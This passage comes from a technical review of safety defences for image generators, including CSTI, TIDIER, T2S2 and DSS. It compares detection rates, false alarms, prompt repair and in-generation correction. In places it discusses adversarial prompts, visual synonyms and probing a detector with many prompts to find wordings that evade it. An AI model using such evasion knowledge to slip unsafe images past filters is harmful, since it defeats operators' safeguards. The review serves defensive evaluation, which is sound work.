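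CSTI's lead over IGD looks real, though its size is uncertain. Li and colleagues' version of IGD caught 95.5% of the I2P nudity prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In Yang, Huang and colleagues' tests on sexual I2P prompts, catching 95% with IGD meant accepting a false-positive rate of 6% in one sample and 26% in another, so the rerun does not seem to have understated IGD's performance. Wukong's scores on the two transformers are less informative, because Li and colleagues had to adapt it to a design it was not built for. The comparison omits FlowGuard, whose developers did not test it against IGD or Wukong either.

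The much larger lead over prompt filters is harder to interpret because it has at least two possible explanations. The denoising steps may contain information that the prompt does not, or CSTI's detectors may have benefited from training on examples of exactly the two concepts in the test, while the prompt filters mostly ran as released. A fairer control would be to train the same logistic regression on the prompt's embedding, using the same 400 examples, but none of the six rival detectors does this. If that control caught 90% of unsafe requests, most of CSTI's advantage would come from its training examples, and an operator could get that much by checking the prompt before denoising starts.

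### Harmless requests that look unsafe

A detector can easily recognize ordinary captions as safe, so Li and colleagues used harder cases from OVERT-mini, a set of 1,800 harmless prompts from *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). *OVERT* used a language model to write prompts that sound dangerous but are not, such as a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft, and kept mainly those that another model tended to refuse. The set has 200 prompts in each of nine categories, including violence, sexual content, privacy and copyright.

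Li and colleagues adapted the trainable detectors on 200 of these prompts and tested all the detectors on the other 1,600. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| GuardT2I | 32.5% | 26.1% |
| Wukong | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| Latent Guard | 16.4% | 14.2% |
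| IGD | 15.8% | 16.2% |
| DAG | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| CSTI | 5.3% | 8.3% |

CSTI and DAG are clearly ahead of the rest, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 they differ by only about two prompts. Some of CSTI's false alarms may be correct, because the supposedly harmless prompts may include some unsafe ones. When Cheng and colleagues had people check a sample, they found that more than 92% of the prompts in each category were harmless.

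The result may also look better than it is for other reasons. CSTI's detectors target nudity and violence, and only two of the nine categories are close to those, so a harmless prompt that sounds like copyright infringement is unlikely to trigger them. If every false alarm on Stable Diffusion 1.4 came from the sexual and violent categories, the false-alarm rate in those two would be about 24%. The paper also gives no detection rates for the adapted detectors. Training on 200 harmless lookalikes should reduce false alarms, but it might also make a detector miss more unsafe requests. Cheng and colleagues found that trade-off among complete image services, where those that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.90).

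### What early stopping saves

Stopping after update 15 reduced the time spent on a request by 61% to 72%. The time fell from 6.6 seconds to 1.9 on Stable Diffusion XL, and from 62.4 seconds to 23.5 on Z-Image. Peak memory on Stable Diffusion XL fell from 18.5 to 7.1 gibibytes. This helps an operator little, because the machine still needs the full amount for every request that passes.

Early stopping saves time only on the requests it stops. If a service stops 5% of its requests, its total generation time falls by only slightly more than 3%, and many of the stopped requests may be harmless ones that users will submit again. The savings would be much larger during an attack, when one person sends thousands of unsafe prompts. Since prompt filters take little computation, it makes sense to run one first and use CSTI only on the requests that pass.

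Deciding earlier would save more time but catch fewer unsafe requests. With a reading at update 5 alone, CSTI caught 88.4% of nudity requests and 85.2% of violent ones at a 5% false-positive rate. A reading at update 15 alone caught 92.2% overall, compared with 94.5% for all three readings together. The two earlier readings therefore add little at a fixed false-positive rate, although they require almost no extra computation.

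Liu, Zhang and Long claim a larger saving for Wukong, with a decision after 1.9 seconds compared with more than 10 seconds for generating a picture and then checking it. Their timings for the separate stages add up to about 7.9 seconds for generating the picture, so most of the saving is real, but part of it depends on how slow the image filter is.

### Requests and pictures

CSTI tries to recognise unsafe requests, whether or not they would have led to unsafe pictures. Li and colleagues chose this approach, arguing that even a failed attack can spoil the picture. The distinction matters because the same prompt can produce both safe and unsafe pictures. Liu, Zhang and Long generated ten pictures for each I2P prompt and found that 32% were unsafe, while 83% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture. In an example from their own collection, a sentence about fingers tracing bare skin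 produced a harmless close-up of hands from one random starting point and a picture labelled sexual from another.

They therefore trained Wukong on labels of the finished pictures, which a vision-language model produced and they partly checked by hand. FlowGuard's labels also come from finished pictures. A detector trained this way can in principle let a suggestive prompt through when the picture is turning out harmless, which is closer to tracing. CSTI also uses the forming image, but it isn't trained to distinguish a harmless outcome from an unsafe one for the same prompt.

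This changes how to read CSTI's scores on I2P. In Huang and colleagues' tests, undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a violent picture for only 13% of the violence prompts they took from I2P. If Li and colleagues' prompts are similar, most of the 83% that CSTI stopped would have given acceptable pictures. Many of the 17% it missed may also have been harmless, so the weak result on I2P is less worrying than it looks. This behavior would suit an operator who wants to refuse anyone asking for violence, but an operator who wants to supply every acceptable picture would do better with labels from pictures, even if accuracy fell somewhat.

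### Separate detectors and untested prompts

Each detector works for one concept on one image model, so the tests needed ten. Training another takes only 400 examples and a logistic regression, and several detectors can share the same readings. False alarms are a bigger problem because they add up across detectors. An operator covering 14 kinds of harm, the number of subcategories in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, would run 14 detectors on every request. If each flagged 5% of harmless requests and their errors were independent, together they would flag about half. Real errors overlap, so the total would be lower, but each detector would still need a much stricter threshold than the one in the tests. FlowGuard partly avoids this problem by using a single classifier for all kinds of harm.

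The adversarial prompts in the tests were also designed to defeat other defences, not CSTI, and come from other researchers' existing collections. Someone who knows which block CSTI reads, or who can submit many prompts and see which it stops, might find wordings that lower the risk score without changing the picture much.

Li and colleagues do not list a set of visual synonyms among their test collections, although they leave one collection, called "Custom", undescribed. Huang and colleagues found that synonyms look almost harmless early in denoising, so a detector that decides at 30% progress could miss them. OVERT does not fill this gap, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately left out prompts that use red paint to suggest blood, which they regard as misuse rather than harmless requests. The comparison of AEGIS with 16 other defences did not include IGD, Wukong or FlowGuard, so there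 is no direct evidence on whether any of the four early detectors would stop the prompts that AEGIS was built for.

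## TIDIER: harmful combinations of harmless elements

AEGIS and CSTI each look for one concept at a time, such as nudity or violence. TIDIER, which Kaippilly Mana and colleagues published in November 2026, is designed for hateful stereotypes, where the harm often comes from pairing an identity group with an object or an action. A picture of a Muslim man is harmless, and so is a picture of explosives in a quarry, but a picture of the man near explosives at an airport repeats a stereotype about terrorism. TIDIER rewrites prompts with such combinations. It also checks the picture near the end of denoising and, if the picture looks hateful, goes back and redoes most of it.

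### Harm that no single element carries

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, give a formal definition of compositional harm. Let F(x) be 1 if x is safe and 0 if it is not, and let G(a, b) be the picture a model makes from the concepts a and b. The combination is harmful if

F(a) = 1, F(b) = 1 and F(G(a, b)) = 0

A syringe and white powder, for example, are each harmless but together suggest drug use. Zhang, Liang and colleagues count a picture as harmful only if it shows both concepts in such a pair, to exclude unrelated unsafe content.

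The paper collected 51 such pairs and tested existing defences on them. Stable Diffusion's safety checker caught none of the harmful pictures, LLaVA-Guard caught 47% and Q16 caught 53%. Extra training helped most with familiar pairs. The catch rate of a classifier called MultiHeaded rose from 21% to 91% when the same pairs could appear in training and testing, but only to 68% when the test used new pairs.

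Concept erasure has a further problem here, because neither element should be erased. *Erasing Concept Combination from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to remove a combination while keeping its parts. When Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested it on SDXL (Stable Diffusion XL), the share of prompts that avoided a harmful picture rose from 23% to 38%, partly because the model left out one of the two concepts. When both appeared, 88% of the pictures were still harmful, compared with 94% before.

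### A graph of stereotypes

TIDIER also relies on a list, but the list is a knowledge graph, in which labelled links between entries record how they relate to each other.

| Type of item | Number | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Category | 15 | Broad grounds for hate, such as religion or disability |
| Concept | 49 | Mostly targets of hate, such as Muslims or gay men |
| Indicator | 679 | Slurs, euphemisms and coded terms |
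| Stereotype pattern | 31 | A type of subject, a relation and a class of object |
| Object class | 50 | Kinds of object or activity, such as weapons or crime |

Each concept has a neutral counterpart, such as "Muslim person", which keeps the identity without the insult. The graph also contains safe contexts. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues wrote seven of the stereotype patterns by hand and extracted the other 24 from three collections of hate speech. They kept a pairing of relation and object class only if it occurred at least 20 times with a known group. Six people with experience in language-model safety, sociolinguistics or content moderation reviewed the graph and judged more than 85% of what they saw to be correct.

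TIDIER needs an anchor for each concept to compare a forming picture with the graph. It used SDXL to generate one picture for each of the 451 indicators that can be shown visually, turned the pictures into vectors with CLIP, and discarded any that were closer to another concept than to their own. This left only 228 pictures, covering 34 concepts. Each concept's anchor is the average of its remaining vectors.

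The other 15 concepts have anchors made from text, which may work poorly for checking pictures. When the researchers compared single words with the picture anchors for another purpose, no similarity exceeded 0.25, because CLIP places text and pictures in somewhat different regions. If the same gap applies here, TIDIER would rarely pick one of these 15 as the closest match to a picture.

### The safety margin

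The margin measures whether a picture is closer to something harmful or to something safe:

m = (similarity to the nearest harmful anchor) − (similarity to the nearest safe anchor)

TIDIER treats the picture as unsafe if m is above a threshold γ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture of a man near explosives has a similarity of 0.62 to the nearest harmful anchor and 0.50 to the nearest safe one, for a margin of 0.12. A picture of a man from the same group working as an architect might score 0.58 and 0.66, for a margin of −0.08. With γ = 0.05, TIDIER would flag only the first picture, although the two pictures have nearly the same similarity to their nearest harmful anchors.

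The subtraction matters because the harmful anchors come from pictures of identity groups, so an ordinary picture of someone from one of these groups may lie close to a harmful anchor. The safe anchors have to offset that resemblance. In a test of prompt repair, removing the safe contexts from the graph raised the over-blocking rate from 12% to 26%.

Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, arrived at nearly the same formula for prompts, and their experiments support pairing harmful examples with harmless ones. A classifier they trained to separate unsafe terms from ordinary ones wrongly flagged 27% of harmless terms on subjects such as combat sports and medical emergencies, compared with 3.4% of other harmless terms. Deleting a broad "unsafe" component from the prompt embeddings also distorted those terms more than other harmless ones. Moving embeddings towards a matched harmless example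 did less damage.

Park, Lee and Shim compare each unsafe example with its own harmless match, while TIDIER uses whichever safe context is nearest. TIDIER could therefore give a high safe score to a picture of a man with explosives in an airport just because the picture looks like an airport.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues found that, in CLIP's vector space, the harmful combinations they tested stayed close to the harmless concepts they were made from and were not necessarily close to text describing the harm. TIDIER's picture anchors may capture more than such text does, but many harmful combinations could still have small margins.

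Kaippilly Mana and colleagues also found visual similarity alone too noisy. They replace the harmful similarity in the formula with a weighted sum:

s = α · (picture similarity) + β · (evidence in the prompt) + η · (support from the graph)

The three weights add up to 1. A picture that looks hateful but comes from a harmless-sounding prompt therefore gets a lower score than it would if only the picture were scored, which could be a weakness against visual synonyms. TIDIER also intervenes if s is above a second threshold, no matter how closely the picture resembles a safe context.

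### Repairing the prompt

Before these steps, TIDIER searches the prompt for the 679 indicators and replaces each one with the concept's neutral counterpart. For example, an anti-gay slur becomes "gay man", so the person still appears in the image.

TIDIER next looks for stereotypes that contain no slur. A parser breaks the prompt into subject, relation and object, and a simpler method takes over when a caption has no verb. In "a Muslim near explosives at an airport", the parts are "a Muslim", "near" and "explosives". TIDIER looks for a stereotype pattern that fits all three. The object fits if it contains a listed synonym, or if its text embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.45 with that of the object class name. TIDIER then uses a template to replace the whole phrase, which gives "a Muslim person walking through an airport".

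Replacing only the identity would not be enough. If a prompt describes a Black man with a noose near a tree, changing "Black man" to "person" still leaves a lynching scene. On 430 prompts that matched a pattern, replacing the subject left 76% of the stereotypes in place, replacing the object left 41%, and replacing the whole phrase left 8%. The researchers counted the remaining stereotypes with the same pattern matcher, so any stereotype it no longer recognised counted as gone. But the prompts' toxicity score also fell, from 0.71 to 0.53 after replacing the subject, 0.39 after replacing the object, and 0.17 after replacing the whole phrase.

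If neither search finds anything, TIDIER compares the embedding of the whole prompt with the concept anchors. If one matches closely, TIDIER adds a request for "a neutral and respectful context".

The table shows each version's F1 score for detecting harmful prompts and how often it blocked harmless ones, measured on 200 prompts that mention identities or other sensitive subjects. Implicit prompts contain a stereotype but no slur. Gemma is a small language model that rewrote prompts without the graph.

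| Method | F1, explicit | F1, implicit | Over-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.72 | 0.54 | 82% |
| Indicators only | 0.91 | 0.41 | 13% |
| Indicators and patterns | 0.91 | 0.79 | 11% |
| All three steps | 0.91 | 0.81 | 12% |

The patterns account for nearly all the improvement on implicit prompts. Gemma produced the least toxic prompts (0.12, compared with 0.21 for TIDIER and 0.69 with no repair) by rewriting almost everything, and it usually removed the identity from harmless prompts. TIDIER did so much less often, but still in 12% of cases, or about 24 of the 200 harmless prompts. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues say that mentioning an identity never triggers a repair by itself, and attribute such errors to prompts whose wording or meaning is close to a harmful concept.

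### Rewinding the picture

TIDIER starts generating from the user's original prompt, even if it has already prepared a repaired one. This shows how the model handles the original wording, so TIDIER can distinguish a hateful prompt that produces a harmless picture from a harmless prompt that produces a hateful one.

After step 46 of 50 (92% progress), TIDIER decodes the latent into a preview and calculates the margin. It checks this late because hateful and harmless pictures are hard to tell apart earlier. If the preview looks unsafe, TIDIER returns to step 18 (36% progress) and denoises again with a new prompt, which combines the repaired prompt with the neutral counterpart of the detected concept.

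The paper presents this return as a single operation and gives no formula for it. *RichControl* (2025), a method for controlling the layout and appearance of generated pictures, returns to an earlier step by adding noise to the latent. A program could also save the latent at step 18 and reload it. The results might differ, because adding noise to a nearly finished picture can leave traces of content that formed after step 18, which the saved latent would not contain.

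Rewinding alone often leaves the harm in place, so TIDIER can also mix in a neutral reference picture. It encodes the reference as a latent and adds noise until it matches step 18. The local version of this repair changes only the region linked to the detected concept:

z_new = z + M · λ · (z_ref − z)

Here z is the rewound latent, z_ref is the reference latent, and λ, normally 0.10, sets the strength. M is a mask with values between 0 and 1 that comes from the cross-attention weights of the words for the detected concept. If z is 0.8 and z_ref is −0.2 at some position, the new value is 0.70 where M = 1, 0.75 where M = 0.5, and 0.80 where M = 0. The mask covered 28% of the picture on average. If the graph has no reference picture for a concept, TIDIER can only rewind.

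The iterative version repeats the local repair while the harm score is above a target. It accepts a new image only if the score has not risen and the image is still close enough to the original. Otherwise it goes back to the best image so far.

In the table, LPIPS measures how different the repaired picture looks from the original, with 0 meaning identical.

| Repair | Harm score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
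| None | 0.86 | 0 |
| Rewinding only | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Reference mixed in everywhere | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Local repair | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Iterative local repair | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Local repair reduced the harm score slightly more than mixing in the reference everywhere, and changed the picture less. Most of the improvement came in the first round, which brought the score to 0.31. The second round brought it to 0.25 and the third to 0.24. In 52% of runs, repair stopped because the score reached the target. Others stopped because the gains became too small, the picture changed too much or the latest round made things worse.

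These harm scores are TIDIER's own, and the iterative version uses the same score to decide which changes to keep. A large drop is therefore unsurprising, and is weak evidence that another judge would find the pictures less hateful.

Kaippilly Mana and colleagues describe several ways the repair fails. TIDIER may identify the wrong concept and mix in an unsuitable reference, which distorts the picture and removes only part of the harm. Local repair may also correct too little when the harm is spread over pose, symbols and background, because the mask has no compact region to select. Mixing in the reference everywhere avoids this but can change harmless details, such as the background or a person's features.

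### Prompt repair does most of the work

The main test used 1,000 prompts: 400 explicit, 400 implicit and 200 harmless. The toxicity scores come from LlavaGuard, a classifier that is not part of TIDIER.

| Defence | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| SAFREE | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| TRCE | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| TIDIER, picture check only | 0.27 | not reported |
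| TIDIER, prompt repair only | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| TIDIER, both | 0.21 | 0.10 |

On SDXL, prompt repair accounts for most of TIDIER's improvement. It lowers toxicity from 0.31 to 0.24, and adding the picture check lowers it only to 0.21. The picture check alone reaches 0.27, barely better than a simple prompt rewriter without the graph (0.28). On Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompt repair accounts for two thirds of the improvement. Prompt repair is a form of blocking, so most of TIDIER's improvement is evidence for blocking with a better-organised list, and only the rest is evidence for tracing.

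The picture check looks much more effective on TIDIER's own score than on LlavaGuard's toxicity score. On the harmful SDXL prompts, adding the check lowered TIDIER's score from 0.55 to 0.24, but LlavaGuard's only from about 0.29 to 0.25. The advertised reduction of "up to 64%" in image toxicity is for Stable Diffusion 1.5. On SDXL the reduction is 32%, and it is about the same for explicit prompts (from 0.40 to 0.26) as for the implicit ones TIDIER was designed to handle (from 0.35 to 0.24).

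The measurements for implicit harm are also the least reliable. The classifier used here belongs to the same family as LLaVA-Guard, which missed more than half of the compositional harms in tests by Zhang, Liang and colleagues. TIDIER also came first when the researchers rescored the Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures with three other classifiers, but two of those, Q16 and MultiHeaded, also miss many compositional harms, and the rescoring left out TRCE. The ranking of the rescored methods is fairly convincing, but the share of stereotypes that remain could be much higher than measured.

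Some of the test prompts may also favour TIDIER. One of the four sources is a collection that several of the same researchers helped to build. Prasad, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *DETONATE*, assembled it from online hate speech, which they selected by searching for slurs and other keywords. Prompts chosen this way are easy to detect for a system that starts by looking for slurs.

Image quality appeared to improve, with the CLIP score on SDXL rising from 0.310 with no defence to 0.340 with both stages. A defence should not normally make pictures match their prompts better. In one of the paper's other tests, the researchers calculated the score against the repaired prompt instead of the original. If they did the same here, the rise would be unsurprising, because the new picture was made to fit the new prompt.

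Prompt repair requires no access to the image model's internals, so it can be used with closed image generators. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) uses this approach against demographic bias, such as showing most chief executives as white men. Its graph has about 1,200 links covering stereotypes, their opposites and cultural details. A language model uses the relevant links to rewrite the prompt, and the system accepts the result only if it scores well for fairness and stays close to the user's meaning. The system does not check the individual pictures that the generator produces.

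### Running time and harmless pictures

On a high-end data-centre processor, SDXL took 16.06 seconds to make a picture without TIDIER. Prompt repair added about a hundredth of a second. With the picture check on, generation took 16.41 seconds if the check found nothing and 28.02 seconds if it led to a repair. A service that repaired 5% of its pictures would average about 17 seconds per picture.

For pictures that need repair, TIDIER saves little time compared with an ordinary filter. Rewinding takes 28 seconds, while discarding the finished picture and starting again from a repaired prompt would take about 32. A single repair involves 78 steps, 46 before the check and 32 after the return to step 18, which would account for most of the 28 seconds. But the paper's harm score of 0.24 for the complete system matches the iterative version, which can need two or three rounds and so may not save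 any time.

After the picture check, local repair changed pictures from harmless prompts fairly little, by an average LPIPS of 0.06, compared with 0.25 for harmful prompts. The average would be zero if TIDIER had left every harmless picture alone. If each repair changed a picture by about 0.25, TIDIER would have altered roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. The test may instead have applied the repair to every picture, whatever the check found, in which case the average doesn't measure false alarms. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues recommend that services tell users when TIDIER has changed their request or picture.

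### What happens when the graph is incomplete

To see how much TIDIER depends on its graph, the researchers removed a growing share of the indicators and stereotype patterns and measured the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The third column shows the effect of adding a procedure that discovers missing concepts.

| Share of the graph kept | F1, implicit | F1, implicit, with discovery | F1, explicit | Toxicity |
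|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.21 |

Explicit detection barely changed, but implicit detection fell sharply. With half the graph, toxicity was 0.21, no better than SAFREE and worse than Safe Latent Diffusion. Nobody knows what share of real stereotypes the full set of 31 patterns covers, so an operator cannot tell which row of the table best applies to their service.

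The graph's links matter as well as its contents. A version with the same indicators, neutral terms and anchors but no links scored 0.61 on implicit prompts, and one with randomly rearranged links scored 0.50. The links also help with some new combinations. When the researchers withheld particular combinations but kept the general types of subject, relation and object, the full graph scored 0.76 on the withheld combinations and the version without links scored 0.54.

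### Finding concepts that nobody listed

The discovery procedure runs outside normal generation and looks for harmful concepts missing from the graph. It saves a prompt or picture for study if the item is not very similar to any known concept, its novelty score is high, and a separate classifier labels it harmful. It then groups similar cases and suggests new concepts from the groups that recur. A person must approve each concept before it enters the graph.

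In a test with some concepts withheld from the graph, the procedure flagged 79% of the prompts that involved them, along with 6% of prompts about known harms and 3% of harmless prompts. The flagged cases led to 11 suggested concepts, and reviewers judged 82% of these correct. TIDIER recognised 32% of the withheld harms before the update and 87% after people reviewed the suggestions and added them to the graph. The share of successful repairs rose from 41% to 72%. Flagging alone raised it only to 44%, presumably because TIDIER cannot choose a neutral counterpart until someone has added the concept.

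However, the novelty scores do not fit the paper's formula. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues define novelty as 1 minus the average similarity to the few nearest concepts. For harmless prompts, they report an average similarity of 0.28 to the single nearest concept and an average novelty of 0.18. The average similarity to several concepts cannot be higher than the similarity to the nearest one, so novelty should be at least 0.72. If the formula is right and the reported value is wrong, harmless prompts are more novel than the withheld harms (0.61), and only the separate classifier prevents the program from saving them.

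The procedure can find a new stereotype only if that classifier already classifies it as harmful. The graph's existing judgements about what is harmful, and what would be a neutral replacement, come mainly from English-language collections and their annotators. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues warn that these judgements may not suit other languages or cultures.

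## Forecasting the finished image to correct it during denoising

TIDIER checks the picture only after denoising is 92% complete, and then has to redo most of the work. The clean estimate, the model's forecast of the finished image, is available at every step. A defence that uses it can start correcting sooner and adjust the correction as the forecast changes.

### Learning how strongly to correct

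Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network called the policy to decide how much correction an image needs. In reinforcement learning, a network tries different actions and learns from the rewards that follow. The rewards here depend on a score for how unsafe the forecast looks:

s = 0.4 · (NudeNet score) + 0.6 · (OpenAI moderation score)

Decoding the forecast and calling two detectors at every check would be slow, so Han and Lee trained another small network, the probe, to predict s directly from the undecoded estimate. They decoded the forecasts and ran the detectors for 5,000 generations to produce its training data.

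With 50 denoising steps, the policy runs at every fifth step. It receives the probe's score, the current progress and simple statistics of the latent and the predicted noise. It also keeps a memory of earlier checks. Its output, a, ranges from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full strength).

Like Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), the correction uses an extra noise prediction for an unsafe text. The program compares how the user's prompt and the unsafe text each change the prediction. Where the two changes have opposite signs, or the unsafe one is smaller than 0.05, it does nothing. Elsewhere it calculates

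ε_new = ε_guided − 3 · a · d

where d is the smaller of the two changes. In the earlier SLD example, the two changes were 0.10 and 0.12, so d is 0.10, and a full correction lowers the guided value from 0.95 to 0.65. SLD's medium setting lowered it to 0.05. With a guidance strength of 7.5, this correction can never remove more than 40% of the push that guidance adds.

The policy learned from 20,000 trial generations. It was rewarded when the probe's score fell after a correction, and penalized for strong corrections and for moving the latent far from its original path. A final reward depended on whether the finished picture was safe, attractive and faithful to the prompt. When Han and Lee removed the rewards given during denoising, the share of unsafe pictures rose from 19% to 31%, probably because a single reward at the end barely indicates which corrections helped.

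The table shows the share of unsafe pictures on 647 I2P prompts and on adversarial versions of them.

| Defence | SD 1.5, ordinary | SD 1.5, adversarial | SD 3, ordinary | SD 3, adversarial | FID, SD 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 49% | 44% | 52% | 14.43 |
| SLD, strongest | 23% | 20% | 24% | 25% | 18.79 |
| SAFREE | 21% | 20% | 23% | 23% | 17.12 |
| Han and Lee | 21% | 17% | 23% | 19% | 15.76 |

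On ordinary prompts the policy only ties with SAFREE. The paper's breakdown by type of harm, which does not quite match these totals, shows the policy ahead by about two points in all four columns. That is a small gain for a system that needs a new policy for each image model, although the system also damages ordinary pictures less.

The policy did much better in a test where someone tampers with generation, replacing a safe prompt with a sexual one partway through and altering the latent. When this happened at 50% progress, 72% of pictures were unsafe with no defence, 68% with SAFREE and 33% with the policy. When it happened at 70% progress, 48% were unsafe with the policy, because fewer steps remained for the correction. An ordinary user of an image service cannot tamper in this way, and someone who controls the software could switch the defence off. The test is still useful evidence that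 the policy responds to what happens during generation.

With a check at every fifth step, Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 2.05 seconds to generate each picture, and the unsafe share was 21%. Checking at every step lowered that share to 17% but increased the time to 4.35 seconds. Checking at every sixth step instead of every fifth raised the unsafe share from 21% to 34%. Such a large jump suggests that an operator who changes the number of denoising steps would have to retune the system.

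### Spending more computation on unsafe requests

Sakurai and colleagues respond to an unsafe forecast by changing the prompt's embedding and starting the picture again. Their system, T2S2, decodes the clean estimate at each of the first 10 of 28 steps. It compares the result with CLIP's text vector for each banned term, such as "nudity", and calculates

L = Σ max(0, similarity − 0.19)

If the similarity to "nudity" is 0.24, L is 0.05. If it is 0.17, L is zero and the program doesn't change the picture. At the first step where L is above zero, the program stops and makes a series of small changes to the embedding to reduce L. It then restarts from the same random noise with the new embedding and checks again. The changes are limited to combinations of 32 patterns because adjusting every number in the embedding freely tends to distort the picture.

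The term "test-time scaling" comes from research on language models, which often give better answers when they use more computation per question. In T2S2, the operator sets the maximum number of restarts and the number of changes before each one. On the adversarial prompts in P4D, the median time per picture rose from 1.91 seconds with the smallest budget to 7.06 seconds with the largest. Ordinary captions took 1.8 to 1.9 seconds whatever the budget, because few of them triggered a restart. CSTI saves time on the requests it stops, so a flood of unsafe prompts would take little computation with CSTI but a lot with T2S2.

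The table shows the share of pictures in which NudeNet found nudity, using its broad list of body parts. T2S2's high setting allows five rounds of five changes.

| Defence | P4D, SD 1.4 | MMA-Diffusion, SD 1.4 | P4D, SD 3.5 | CLIP score, SD 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 48.4% | 44.8% | 25.93 |
| SLD, strongest | 65.7% | 43.8% | 24.4% | 24.25 |
| SAFREE | 54.4% | 28.4% | 21.7% | 25.85 |
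| AdvUnlearn | 1.3% | 3.8% | not tested | 23.59 |
| T2S2, medium | 19.7% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 25.28 |
| T2S2, high | 5.4% | 6.9% | 6.1% | 25.25 |

T2S2 beats SLD and SAFREE by a wide margin. AdvUnlearn stops even more adversarial prompts but loses over two points of CLIP score. The paper's FID comparison is less helpful because some of the values probably measure distance from the undefended model's own pictures instead of real photographs. It lists an erasure method called SPM at 2.78, far below the 13.0 it gives elsewhere for the undefended model.

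T2S2 can also block cartoon characters. GPT-4o-mini recognised the banned character in 83.5% of undefended pictures and in none of those made with T2S2's high setting, while recognition of other characters fell only from 84.1% to 79.8%. Like SLD, T2S2 performed worse with a longer list of banned concepts. When it banned nudity, Mickey Mouse and Elsa together, 24% of P4D prompts still produced nudity. Adding Picasso's style to the list raised this to 34% and increased the FID from 12.8 to 27.2. Sakurai and colleagues suspect that each extra term narrows the range of pictures that satisfy all of them.

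L does not reward keeping the rest of the prompt. If nudity is closely tied to the subject, the easiest way to reduce L may be to drop the subject, and some failures are abstract textures or unrelated objects, which NudeNet would count as successes. The program also stops checking at 36% progress, and if the last permitted round fails, it generates the picture anyway.

### Fixed and adjustable correction

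*SafeGuide* argues against any fixed correction strength. Unsafe content appears at different points for different prompts, so a fixed schedule corrects harmless prompts too strongly, which damages the picture, and harmful ones too weakly. SafeGuide's correction follows a bell-shaped curve over the denoising steps. A policy trained with reinforcement learning chooses when the curve peaks and how high it goes, based on the prompt's meaning and the phase of generation. If the policy uses nothing else, it could not react when a harmless-sounding prompt starts to produce an unsafe picture, whereas Han and Lee's policy could.

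*Inference Time Concept Removal Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes the same dilemma, in which too much negative guidance causes artefacts or drift from the prompt and too little fails under attack. *SP-Guard* (Yu and Moon, 2025) sets the guidance strength from the estimated harmfulness of the prompt and corrects only the unsafe regions of the image. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) is an add-on for SLD and SAFREE that determines at each step what to suppress, what to preserve and how strongly to act.

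Han and Lee tested adjustable correction by replacing their policy's choices with a constant a = 0.5. The highest unsafe score in each batch of 25 pictures rose from an average of 0.68 to 0.76, and FID worsened from 15.76 to 17.21. This supports adjustable correction only modestly, because a different constant might have done better.

### Moving towards a harmless neighbour

SLD and AEGIS push the image away from something unsafe without specifying where it should go instead. Dynamic Semantic Steering (*DSS*; Gong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) moves the network's activations towards harmless references that are close in meaning to the unsafe concept.

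To find these references, a language model writes 256 descriptions of the unsafe concept. The program locates the point where their embeddings are most crowded, moves outward to the edge of the crowd, and picks the nearest harmless photo captions. During generation, it reads a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network and calculates

S = u / (u + h)

where u is the similarity to the average activation for the unsafe descriptions, and h is the similarity to the average for the harmless captions. If S is above a threshold, the program replaces the activation f with

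f_new = f + a · (H − U)

a = (f − H) · (U − H) / ((1 + λ) · |U − H|²)

Here U is the unsafe average, H is a blend of the harmless references, weighted towards those most like the current activation, and a larger λ makes the change smaller. Suppose U = (1, 0.5), H = (0, 0.5) and f = (0.8, 0.9). At λ = 1, a is 0.4 and the new activation is (0.4, 0.9). At λ = 0, the new activation would be (0, 0.9). The second number stays at 0.9 in both cases because it is the same in U and H, so whatever it represents should survive.

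This correction is much gentler than the one in AEGIS, for which Huang and colleagues found milder changes too weak. A gentler correction may be enough in DSS because it is applied to the text embedding as well as the attention layers. When DSS corrected only the embedding, 9.4% of nudity prompts still succeeded. When it corrected only attention, 16.7% did, and when it corrected both, none did.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DSS reduced the attack success rate from 69.4% to 0% for sexual prompts, from 92% to 19% for weapons, and from 85% to 35.5% for violence. With SLD, the rates were 17.8%, 66.5% and 59%. These figures come from the Q16 classifier, which missed most explicit pornography when Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used it as a filter, so the true rate for sexual prompts may be higher than 0%. Generation with DSS took 2.39 seconds per image, compared with 3.05 for SLD and about 1.9 for models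 with edited weights.

Gong and colleagues also tested the detector on unsafe prompts that gave safe pictures and safe prompts that gave unsafe ones. Scores based on the text overlapped heavily between the two groups, while the attention scores separated them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.997. This is direct evidence that the forming image contains information the prompt does not. But the researchers constructed these cases themselves, so the detector might do worse on the mix of requests that a service receives.

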